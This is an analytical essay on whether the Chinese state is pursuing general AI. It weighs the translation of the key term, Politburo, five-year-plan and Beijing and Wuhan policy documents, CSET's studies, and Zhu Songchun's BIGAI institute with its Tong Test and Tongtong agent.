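# Evidence of a state-directed Chinese push toward general AI

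## What "general AI" means in Chinese policy, and which documents carry weight

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to make the country a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. Since 2023 Chinese leaders have also called for developing 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), most literally "general artificial intelligence", or general AI for short. Foreign analysts disagree about what the leadership means by this term and how much it wants the technology. The disagreement matters outside China because American officials and AI companies often argue for developing AI quickly on the ground that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

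Some analysts think the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025, Jamestown Foundation) places AGI among the top priorities of the Communist Party's technology planners. Others think Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" staged by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case. It finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and no central project to build it.

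Alternatively, the state may want very capable AI, whether or not it reaches human level, provided the Party can control it. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) suspect that officials back alternatives to language models (the text-trained networks behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek) partly because language models are hard to censor.

One can hold more than one of these views. Johnson thinks that frontier research and wide deployment reinforce each other, and a government that insists on control may still want AGI. The views differ mainly in their predictions about what the state will pay for and which aim it will give up when two conflict. But much of the disagreement starts with how a single term is translated.

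### One term, several translations

The term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, meaning "general" or "general-purpose", with 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use 通用 just as readily for computer chips, but the full term originated as a name for AGI. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang trace it to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept that Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose translations and studies supply much of the English-language evidence on Chinese AI.

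Usage has since loosened. According to Heide's June 2023 post, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators into English choose between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on context. The last two differ little, so the main choice is between AGI and something broader and vaguer. Heide also quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* that makes no comparison with people, "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". ChinaTalk recounts a 2023 op-ed in *People's Daily* that contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described the general kind as being in its early stages.

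Translators disagree on how to render the key term in the title of Beijing city's May 2023 measures, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施. The Beijing Municipal Government's English website uses "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The measures are also cited by name in a plan the city issued a year later, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), and CSET's translation of that plan uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". Johnson, who argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI, uses "General Artificial Intelligence". Most of the measures seem to concern general-purpose AI rather than human-level AI. For example, the city's English page describes using "AGI technologies" to answer residents' enquiries and handle customer support for banks, which doesn't require human-level ability. One item, on new paths to general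 AI, is more forward-looking.

CSET's own usage has varied. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (July 2022) rejected the term "AGI" as ambiguous and too tied to human minds. From hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the Chinese term referred to the pursuit of more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level. CSET's translators took the same view in a note to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, January 2025), an interview with Zhu Songchun, director of the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. They explained that they chose "general purpose" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

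That note doesn't fit the interview well, because Zhu describes something much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot. Zhu says a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values. Zhu also wants its way of representing the world to be equivalent to a person's.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, which Hannas and Chang published the same month, also avoids "AGI", though CSET's web page for it uses the term. In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues explain that "AGI" has historically been associated with features of biological minds, such as emotion and consciousness, that a general AI may not need. Yet they define "general artificial intelligence" as AI that equals or outdoes people in most mental skills, including planning and creativity, which in effect describes AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), published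 in May, uses "AGI" in its subtitle, presents the city as a "springboard" to AGI and describes AGI as China's national goal. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues 2025), published in December, is subtitled "A Path to AGI".

The definition changed along with the label. When Hannas and colleagues write in January 2025 that general AI is a "state-sponsored goal" in China, they cite their own 2022 study, in which the term covered AI well short of human level. Evidence that the state wants broadly capable AI is thus used as evidence that it wants human-level AI, without any new Chinese document to support the change.

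In reply, Hannas and Chang told Kuo that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is a fair observation, but it also means that "AGI" in a Chinese document may not refer to human-level AI. On Beijing's English page, officials write "AGI" when they mean software for a bank's help desk. Other Chinese authors plainly mean human-level AI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article by Rong and Hu in the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily*, treats AGI as more intelligent than existing AI and on a par with people.

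So the term proves little by itself, and readers need to check what each document directs people to build. Even within one passage, the same word can be translated in two ways. In the national five-year plan of March 2026, the adjective 通用 modifies both "AI" and "large models". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian translates the first phrase as "Artificial General Intelligence" and the second as "general-purpose large models".

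### Did the 2017 plan contain an AGI goal?

If China has had an AGI goal since 2017, its recent statements continue a long policy; otherwise, something changed around 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Johnson argues for continuity, saying that the 2017 plan already made "generalizable" intelligence a research target. "No, the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan did not include a goal …" argues the opposite. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the article's argument is that the Chinese phrase is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

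The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017) uses the term 通用人工智能 ("general AI") once. The term appears in a box listing eight areas of basic theory, in the last of five topics under "big-data intelligence": 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI". The plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 do not mention it. The 2030 goals are a world-leading position overall, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Elsewhere in the plan, 通用 describes chips and software, where "general-purpose" is the only natural translation.

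Johnson also relies on a line in the plan about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". This is weak support, because generalisation in machine learning means performing well on data a system was not trained on, and even a program that only recognises faces needs to do that. Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the Chinese term, but the same article quotes the passage that contains it.

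In the plan's passage on basic theory, the State Council sets an explicit human benchmark, but for people and machines working together. It calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", with a human "in the loop", whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. Someone arguing that China is pursuing general AI could cite this line more plausibly than either of these, though it sets no target for a machine working alone.

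*Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, comes closest to the wording of the policy documents. According to Sinolytics, China has not officially made AGI a national goal, though the idea goes back to a mention in the 2017 plan, which the accompanying white paper describes as a topic for exploratory research. Heide likewise finds that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems, and dates the change in policy to April 2023.

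### Which documents carry weight

A mention of general AI carries more weight in some Chinese policy documents than in others. In descending order of authority, the relevant documents are readouts of Politburo meetings, five-year plans, State Council plans and opinions, ministry plans, city and district measures, and proposals by scientists. Some of the firmest funding figures, however, appear in the lowest-ranking documents.

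A Politburo readout is a short official summary of a meeting of the Party's 24 most senior officials. A readout in April 2023 was the first to call for attaching importance to the development of general AI. Readouts don't set budgets or deadlines, but they carry weight because lower-level officials have reason to show that they are responding. Heide reports that the city of Beijing published two documents on general AI within weeks. The industry ministry also made general AI a focus of a funding round, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that this involved little, since the ministry listed it alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

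Five-year plans set priorities for the whole country. One commenter in the *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* discussion says, without giving a source, that these priorities usually enter the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and that the 2026–2030 plan therefore commits resources in a way the 2017 AI plan never did. Even if this is generally true, the promotion criteria may do little for general AI, because the plan's only instruction on general AI is to "explore" paths towards it, and exploration is much harder for an official to demonstrate than a new data centre or the number of factories using AI.

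The State Council can assign work to ministries and provinces. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls its 2017 plan a "seminal document". To push the plan forward, the State Council set up an office in the science ministry, ordered annual and mid-term evaluations, and told departments to divide up the tasks and name who was responsible. The plan was vaguer about funding, telling departments to draw on existing funds, with the state guiding and the market leading. A new national AI project did follow, but by ChinaTalk's account it spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. In August 2025 the State Council also issued the AI+ Opinions, a directive on spreading AI through the economy, with a timetable that runs to 2035.

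Ministries turn these texts into programmes. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, in DigiChina's *Translation*, was one of the first to implement the 2017 plan, and it set measurable targets for AI products and their use in manufacturing. Ministries can also open funding rounds and choose who receives the money. Their omissions are therefore informative, because a goal that no ministry adopts has no budget line and no official responsible for it.

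City and district measures are the most detailed, though they have the narrowest reach. In its 2024 AI+ plan, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform names an office responsible for each task, from robotics to online censorship. The city offers up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) towards each major project, and vouchers to companies that build on the resulting models. Its targets for the end of 2025 include three to five foundation models (large models that others can adapt), 100 models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories. These targets are specific enough that officials can fail to meet them, but they all concern language models and their uses, and none defines a level of general intelligence to reach. Haidian, the Beijing district with some 1,300 AI companies, published its own three-year plan in 2024 for AI that learns through a body, such as a robot's.

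Scientists' speeches and proposals are not binding. Zhu sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but cannot spend its money. Yet quotations from such figures fill much of the English-language literature, where they are sometimes presented as more official than they are. For instance, Hannas and colleagues cite a March 2024 remark by Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that China must explore general AI by multiple paths, and present it as a national-level statement. It was one senior scientist's advice at the time, and became policy two years later, when very similar wording appeared in the five-year plan.

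## The case that the state is pursuing general AI

The case for a state push towards general AI rests more on the sequence of official documents than on any one of them. Over three years the term appeared in a Politburo readout, then in city programmes, and then in the national five-year plan, while Chinese institutes published research on the technical routes those programmes name. The claim, which doesn't depend on there being a secret crash project, is that the leadership wants general AI, has encouraged lower levels of government to work towards it, and backs several routes in case language models fall short.

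### The Politburo and Beijing city in 2023

In late April 2023 the Politburo declared, in Heide's translation, that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展). In the same sentence it called for an innovation ecosystem and attention to preventing risks. It specified no funding amount, date or technology. The statement is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger because Beijing's city government acted on it so quickly.

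On 30 May the Beijing Municipal Government published its 21 measures on general AI: three on computing power, three on data, five on models, six on uses (government services, medicine, science, finance, driving and city management) and four on regulation. Heide reports that officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, and to draw more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Local teams building large models would apparently have priority in using it.

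The five items on models (7 to 11) matter most here. Item 7 covers algorithms for large models, including methods for reasoning and for training on many chips at once. Item 8 covers tools to clean, label and screen training data, item 9 benchmarks and open platforms for testing models, and item 10 the compilers and training systems that models need to run on AI chips. Any company building a chatbot would want all four. In item 11, the city commits to "fundamental theoretical frameworks" for general AI. It also promises to explore new paths through general-purpose agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), embodied AI (which learns through a real or simulated body) and brain-inspired AI (modelled on the brain's structure or learning rules).

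Item 11, on brain-inspired computing, is the document's best evidence that the state is pursuing general AI. The technology won't improve a service like a bank's help desk for years, if ever, so a city that wanted only useful products could have left it out. But it is one of 21 items, and the official English text gives no target or funding amount for it.

The same day, the Beijing Municipal Government also issued its *Implementation Plan* (2023) for turning the capital into a globally influential AI hub. The plan sets 16 tasks for 2023–2025, such as developing domestic AI chips and opening up public data, and creates a special task force to coordinate them. The first task includes basic research on general-purpose agents. The headline targets are for the size of the industry. The city wanted its core AI industry to grow by 10% a year to 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 2025, and related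 industries to pass 1 trillion yuan, according to Jin's *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023).

Heide read the Politburo's statement and the city's response as a "clear policy shift" towards the approach of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. That seems right about the technology, since most of the measures on models support large language models. It is weaker evidence that the state is pursuing general AI, because a government can want OpenAI's products without sharing the company's goal.

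### Robots in Haidian, a simulated society in Wuhan

Haidian district's plan for 2024–2026, published in April 2024, covers the embodied AI mentioned in item 11. The district intended the plan as a platform for the whole country, according to the December 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues. In February 2025, Haidian launched China's first industrial park for embodied AI. That same month, the city of Beijing announced its own plan for 2025–2027 to develop more than 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

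An auditor could check these commitments, but they concern robots. One text connects them to general AI. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide for grading embodied systems. Its top grade, G5, is AGI, but the guide doesn't oblige anyone to reach that grade.

For the December 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues compiled a timeline of policy since 2023, statements by leading scientists, a list of robotics centres in nine cities, and a count of Chinese papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025. The output of papers has risen since the second quarter of 2023, but from a low base. Tsinghua, the most productive institution, has 43. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China is on a path to enrich its economy and reach AGI at the same time, and that influential scientists and policymakers see "no contradiction" between the two. They also concede that it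 is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only make better robots. This uncertainty limits what the Beijing and Haidian plans can show, since they would look the same in either case.

Wuhan's programme began before the Politburo's statement. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake development zone announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform, at first to bring AI into local industry and research. In November 2022 Peking University and the city set up a second institute, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions in which officials can try out policies. In a May 2025 study based on Chinese news reports, government notices and institutes' websites, Hannas and colleagues describe Wuhan as the test bed for an alternative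 route to AGI, which its backers intend to extend to the whole country.

Most of the figures on hardware and staff also come from Wuhan. The Institute of Automation planned a team of 200 researchers for its Wuhan offshoot. The computing centre behind the platform opened with 100 petaflops (one petaflop is 1,000 trillion calculations a second) and had 400 by September 2024. China Mobile claims 1,500 for a centre there, and the whole city was projected to have 30,000 in 2025. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly one petaflop at the precision usually used in AI training, so the platform's centre equals about 400 H100s if Wuhan counts the same way. Some 300 companies were using the centre. Its capacity suits a regional service for industry and is tiny compared with the American clusters of 100,000 chips.

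Hannas and colleagues cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation invites research on realistic simulations of interacting agents. This fits the project, but the passage does not mention Wuhan or a social simulator. Zhu's own examples of the simulator's uses include managing megacities and monitoring people's movements. A city government might pay for that whether or not it led to general AI.

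### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan of March 2026 is the most authoritative text supporting the case. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a translation by EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, renders the relevant clause as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The clause ends a sentence that encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. The next sentence is about large language models, which are to be improved through "high-value application scenarios". Slightly earlier, the plan provides for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters. Advocates of the state-push view could make more of this provision, since anyone hoping to reach AGI by scaling would need such clusters, although anyone planning to serve AI to a billion people would need them too.

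*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first "consequential" national policy document to mention AGI. Trivium's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first "major" one to do so explicitly. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI, is more careful, describing the clause as the term's first appearance in a major national document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023. Neither organisation counts the 2017 plan, which includes the term in a list of theoretical topics. The clause is a first in a narrower sense, since no earlier five-year plan had one like it and no earlier national plan treated general AI as something to develop rather than a subject for mathematical theory.

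Both organisations read the wording as cautious. Trivium China takes "exploring" as a hedge by a government that isn't yet convinced scaling is the only route and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Concordia AI sees no near-term timeline in the wording and no confidence in a single path, and thinks the government is still focused on nearer-term applications. In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in its predecessor. Only one of the 52 refers to general AI. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan points out that the Government Work Report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention general AI. A commentary in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's tone on AI as a whole "remarkably subdued".

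An advocate can answer that the hedge concerns only the method. A government may doubt the leading approach to general AI and still want to build it, and "explore" is a sensible instruction when nobody knows how. This is a fair answer, but the clause could reflect either a firm commitment or just a wish to keep the option open. The planners attached no budget, deadline or responsible ministry to it, any of which would help distinguish the two.

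### Beijing's plans of 2026

The city of Beijing issued at least five plans touching on AI in 2026. In January it announced nine initiatives to lift its core AI industry past 1 trillion yuan ($142.5 billion), according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). In July it published ten measures on AI agents, with up to 100 million yuan in project funding, according to Chi's *北京出台新政加快智能体引领产业发展* (2026). In September it issued one plan for the digital economy and another for high-tech industry. In November it issued a plan for embodied AI robots that aims for five world-class makers of humanoid robots by 2028, according to *北京市、エンボディドAIロボット産業のイノベーション拠点構築を目指す* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. None of these plans has general AI in its title.

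The July measures come closer to the frontier than anything in the 2023 package. *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出"加速度"* (2026), the city's own account of the launch, reports that officials promised to support new model architectures and training methods for continual learning and "autonomous evolution" (自主进化), with the aim of continually breaking through the upper limit of intelligence (不断突破智能上限). The officials endorsed a drive by Tang Jie, founder of the Beijing model company Zhipu, to make foundation models as capable as possible. They also admitted that high-performance computing power remained scarce. This is stronger evidence than the five-year plan's clause for the view that Chinese officials want intelligence raised as far as possible, though it comes from a city and the package is largely about putting agents to use.

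In its September plans, Beijing still pursues the alternative routes of item 11, but no longer under the label it first gave them. In the digital economy plan, the city seeks globally leading breakthroughs in foundation models and proposes to explore new architectures (Jiemian, *北京：推动人工智能基础模型全球争先*, 2026). In the plan for high-tech industry, it wants to extend a first-mover advantage in brain-inspired AI, computing in space and atomic-scale manufacturing (*Beijing News*, *北京发布"十五五"时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划*, 2026).

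### The published research

In two earlier studies, Hannas, Chang and their CSET colleagues tried to find out whether Chinese scientists were doing the work that officials announced in their plans.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues used public sources to profile some 30 organisations working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces, chosen partly for their declared aims. They concluded that China's research establishment welcomes general AI and is working towards it, but their definition of general AI includes systems below human level. At Xiamen University, for example, an "artificial brain" project had ended in 2011, and ten years later they looked for signs of a revival. They found papers on AGI themes, joint papers with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and a visiting post for Ben Goertzel. They did not find an active AGI programme, but called this "likely a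 distinction without a difference". Many computer science faculties would count as pursuing AGI by that standard.

The 2022 study also provides some funding figures, which are rare. From incomplete records, it identified 118 National Natural Science Foundation grants for brain-related AI work in 2018 and 2019, totaling $13.7 million, or about $116,000 each. Two further grants to scientists in Wuhan, for mapping and imaging the brain, totaled another $13 million. Local governments and other funders typically add to such grants.

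The second study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), is more systematic. The researchers listed a dozen areas they consider precursors of AGI, including memory, common-sense reasoning and emotion recognition. They searched journal databases for work in these areas, using Chinese and English terms, and with expert help narrowed the results to 850 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022. They found Chinese work in every area and judged the country's claims to be pursuing AGI "genuine". CSET's one-page *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* goes further and describes the movement towards broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy".

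The method can't support that last step. The researchers deliberately excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, and said so, which means the 850 can't show what share of Chinese AI research aims at general AI. They also didn't compare China with any other country, and American universities publish on memory and common sense too. They concede that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgments used to select the papers. CSET credits five Beijing institutions with 587 of the papers, or about 70%, but this figure must be too high because it adds the institutions' separate totals and so counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of them. Beijing is clearly still the centre, even with a lower share.

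The researchers rely on the 2017 plan to link this work to the state. They say the plan announced the aim of general AI, but its stated goals don't mention it. Whatever the leadership intends, the 850 papers establish that many capable Chinese scientists are working on problems beyond the next chatbot.

### From plans to intent

City officials have their own reasons to write plans like Beijing's. Jin reports that around the time of the 2023 measures, Shanghai extended its interest subsidies for AI projects to 2027 and Shenzhen issued an action plan covering computing power, data and talent. Cities competing for the same companies would produce such plans even if nobody in the leadership cared about AGI. They would also adopt whatever vocabulary the leadership used.

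The titles of Beijing's policies fit this explanation rather well: general AI in 2023, AI+ in 2024, agents in 2026. According to Wang (2026) in *China City News*, the city drew up its 2024 AI+ plan partly to implement the general AI measures. So within 14 months, a policy on general AI had become targets for the number of industry models and success stories. But competition for industry doesn't explain everything. Beijing has kept brain-inspired AI in its plans since 2023, although brain-inspired AI and basic theory offer little to a mayor who needs output figures by the end of a three-year plan.

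Public sources also reveal more about aims than budgets, because institutes and scientists advertise their ambitions but have little reason to publish their accounts. The grants that CSET found for brain-related work in 2018 and 2019 come to about $27 million. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city's AI industry raised more than $13 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 500 times as much. The years differ and the grant records have gaps, but nothing in the four CSET studies suggests that the state is spending anything close to that amount on alternative routes to general AI. CSET rightly warns that governments don't publish all their strategic research, so a larger programme could exist, but that possibility isn't evidence that the state is pursuing general AI.

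## Zhu Songchun's institute and the Chinese case against relying on language models

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) pursues embodied AI, one of the alternative routes in item 11 of Beijing's 2023 measures. The city government and the science ministry backed its founding in 2020, according to Johnson. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese AI lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission. That makes it a good case for checking whether state money is going towards AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is one of China's most persistent critics of language models.

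### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu comes from Hubei province, took a doctorate at Harvard and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. A year later he shared the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on breaking images down into patterns. In 2020 he moved to Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* (2020) reported that the university was then setting up BIGAI as a separate body with the city and the central government. Peking University's profile of Zhu dates his directorships of both institutes to that year.

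BIGAI's size is hard to determine because, according to CSET, it is operationally merged with AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities. It had space for 1,000 staff and had recruited some 30 leading scientists trained in America and Britain. In its 2023 study of the institute, CSET judged that Zhu's earlier work and professional network made the project credible.

American agencies had paid for much of that earlier work. In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) announced an inquiry into federal grants for projects Zhu had led, which *Newsweek* put at a total of at least $30 million. The US Navy gave two grants worth $1.2 million to one of Zhu's former projects in 2021, after Zhu had moved to China. In its letter, the committee cited Zhu's remarks about winning an international technology competition as a reason to stop the funding.

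Those words closely match a proposal Zhu made in March 2023 to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* (2023) translates the proposal, in which Zhu urged China to raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb and asked for Chinese-controlled clusters of research, industry and investment funds, planned at national level.

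The proposal is better evidence of what Zhu wanted than of what the state was doing, since he presumably wouldn't have asked for a national crash programme if one already existed. Other delegates that month wanted the state to support the technology Zhu rejects. Liu Qingfeng, president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, asked for a public computing platform for large models, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 wanted a Chinese counterpart to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Three years later, the five-year plan included an instruction to officials to "explore" paths to general AI, which is much less than Zhu had requested.

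### "Small data, big task"

Zhu's technical programme starts from a criticism of how companies train language models. They give a network trillions of words and one simple task, predicting the next word. Zhu calls this "big data, small task" and wants the reverse, a system that learns from few examples and can then handle many kinds of task, much as a child does. Such a system needs some common sense about how objects behave and what people want.

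BIGAI has designed the CUV framework to meet the three requirements that Zhu listed for Yuan (unlimited tasks, self-chosen tasks and built-in values). Zhu explained the framework to Tencent Technology in July 2026, in *中国AI产业，不要被"马斯克信仰"带偏* ("China's AI industry should not let 'Musk worship' lead it astray"). C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers capabilities such as perception, language, movement and learning. V is a value function, which drives the choice of goals. For example, a household robot with this design could clean up a spilled drink without being asked. U would let it recognise the spill and handle a cloth, V would lead it to choose a dry floor as a goal, and C would combine the two into a plan.

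Zhu puts architecture ahead of data because he thinks architecture limits what training can achieve. He told Tencent Technology that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of training takes an animal past the limits of its own. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't establish where a language model's limits are.

### The Tong Test and Tongtong

BIGAI built its own test to measure progress. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual environment with realistic physical and social interactions that can generate an unlimited number of tasks. The test rates abilities (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) separately from values. The values come in five grades, from elementary and advanced "self-value" through two grades of social value to "group value". The test also sets out five levels on the way to AGI, modeled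 on developmental tests for infants.

The central government has helped to pay for Zhu's definition of general AI. Peng and colleagues give their affiliation as the National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence at BIGAI, and the National Key Research and Development Program funded the Tong test, according to Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023).

According to Nanowerk (2023), the test's five benchmarks for AGI are infinite tasks, self-driven task generation, value alignment, causal understanding and embodiment. A system that has no body or acts only on instructions does badly on these benchmarks, even if it is otherwise very capable. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Mindplex that the test looked "fairly reasonable" but measured human-like AGI rather than AGI in general.

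BIGAI's candidate for general AI is Tongtong, an agent trained in a simulated town with over a hundred detailed interiors. The institute released version 3.0 on 29 March 2026. He Liang (2026) reports in *全球首个通用智能人"通通"3.0版亮相* that Tongtong can look for books and videos to learn from without being told to, and that it has the mind of a child of five or six. An institute engineer said that Tongtong's visible chain of reasoning removes the root cause of the hallucinations (confident falsehoods) that language models produce.

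These are BIGAI's own assessments. Tencent Technology makes a narrower claim, that some of Tongtong's cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached that age by the team's own standard. It adds that Tongtong's commercial value is still unproven, and asks whether Zhu's approach is foresight or an academic bet that has yet to produce a result. Because BIGAI built both the agent and the test, an outside test would be much stronger evidence of progress than the release of another version.

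BIGAI's robots are easier to judge. In March 2026 it unveiled a control framework that lets humanoid robots do backflips and martial arts kicks using a single algorithm, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). That suggests real engineering skill, but it doesn't show that the robots have values.

### How many Chinese scientists agree?

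Others in China share Zhu's doubts about language models. For their January 2025 study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas and colleagues collected public statements by ten senior scientists and searched for papers that supported those statements. They concluded that "major elements" of China's AI community question whether language models can reach general AI and are considering or pursuing other routes.

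The ten disagree about what to do instead. Zhu thinks making language models bigger is like climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences would copy the brain's structure, using networks whose artificial neurons fire in timed pulses. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, and Li Wu, a neuroscientist, also think the current approach won't produce real intelligence. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, listed faults in language models, such as weak logic and failure to detect their own errors, but did not say in the remarks quoted that the approach can't produce real intelligence.

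The other five would build on language models. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine them with physical principles and structured knowledge. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects scaling to keep working but would add brain-inspired and embodied AI. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences think that interacting with an environment would help language models develop towards general AI. Tang Jie, whose company Zhipu builds language models, thinks human-level AI will need a body but also thinks scaling "still has a long way to go". Many researchers at OpenAI or Google could agree with most of these views.

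Zhu, Zeng and Li, who are among the critics, also have an interest in the outcome because they all run laboratories that study alternatives to language models. Hannas and colleagues discount Western companies' optimism about language models because those companies sell them, and these critics' views should be discounted for the same kind of reason.

The search for papers was less systematic than it looks. Hannas and colleagues searched CSET's database for papers since 2021 that combined a term for AGI with a term for language models, and found about 35. Web searches, mainly of Chinese institutes' sites, added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic, and an expert picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general. The expert therefore chose papers that fitted the thesis, and nobody counted the papers that were hopeful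 about language models, so the study can't show how common the doubts are. A random sample of Chinese papers on general AI, sorted by their view of language models, would have been more useful.

Several of the 24 seem, from their titles, to be about making language models work better, through more efficient fine-tuning, adaptation to specialist fields, or better prompts. A paper on economics welcomes ChatGPT as opening a "new big paradigm space" for research. Tang and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, helped write the last paper on the list, which is on controlling what a model writes. Researchers may work on fixing a technology's faults whether or not they believe it will reach general AI. Zhu is a named author of six of the 24, so a quarter of the list reflects his programme.

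The study establishes that eminent Chinese scientists, some backed by state institutes, want routes other than pure scaling. Hannas and colleagues suggest that this diversity may give China an advantage in the race to general AI, much as early state investment did in solar panels, though any such advantage would depend on progress in language models stalling.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning, that there is no theoretical basis for hoping one will emerge, and that having models write out intermediate steps doesn't supply the missing "reasoning engine". Zhu likewise said the models lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

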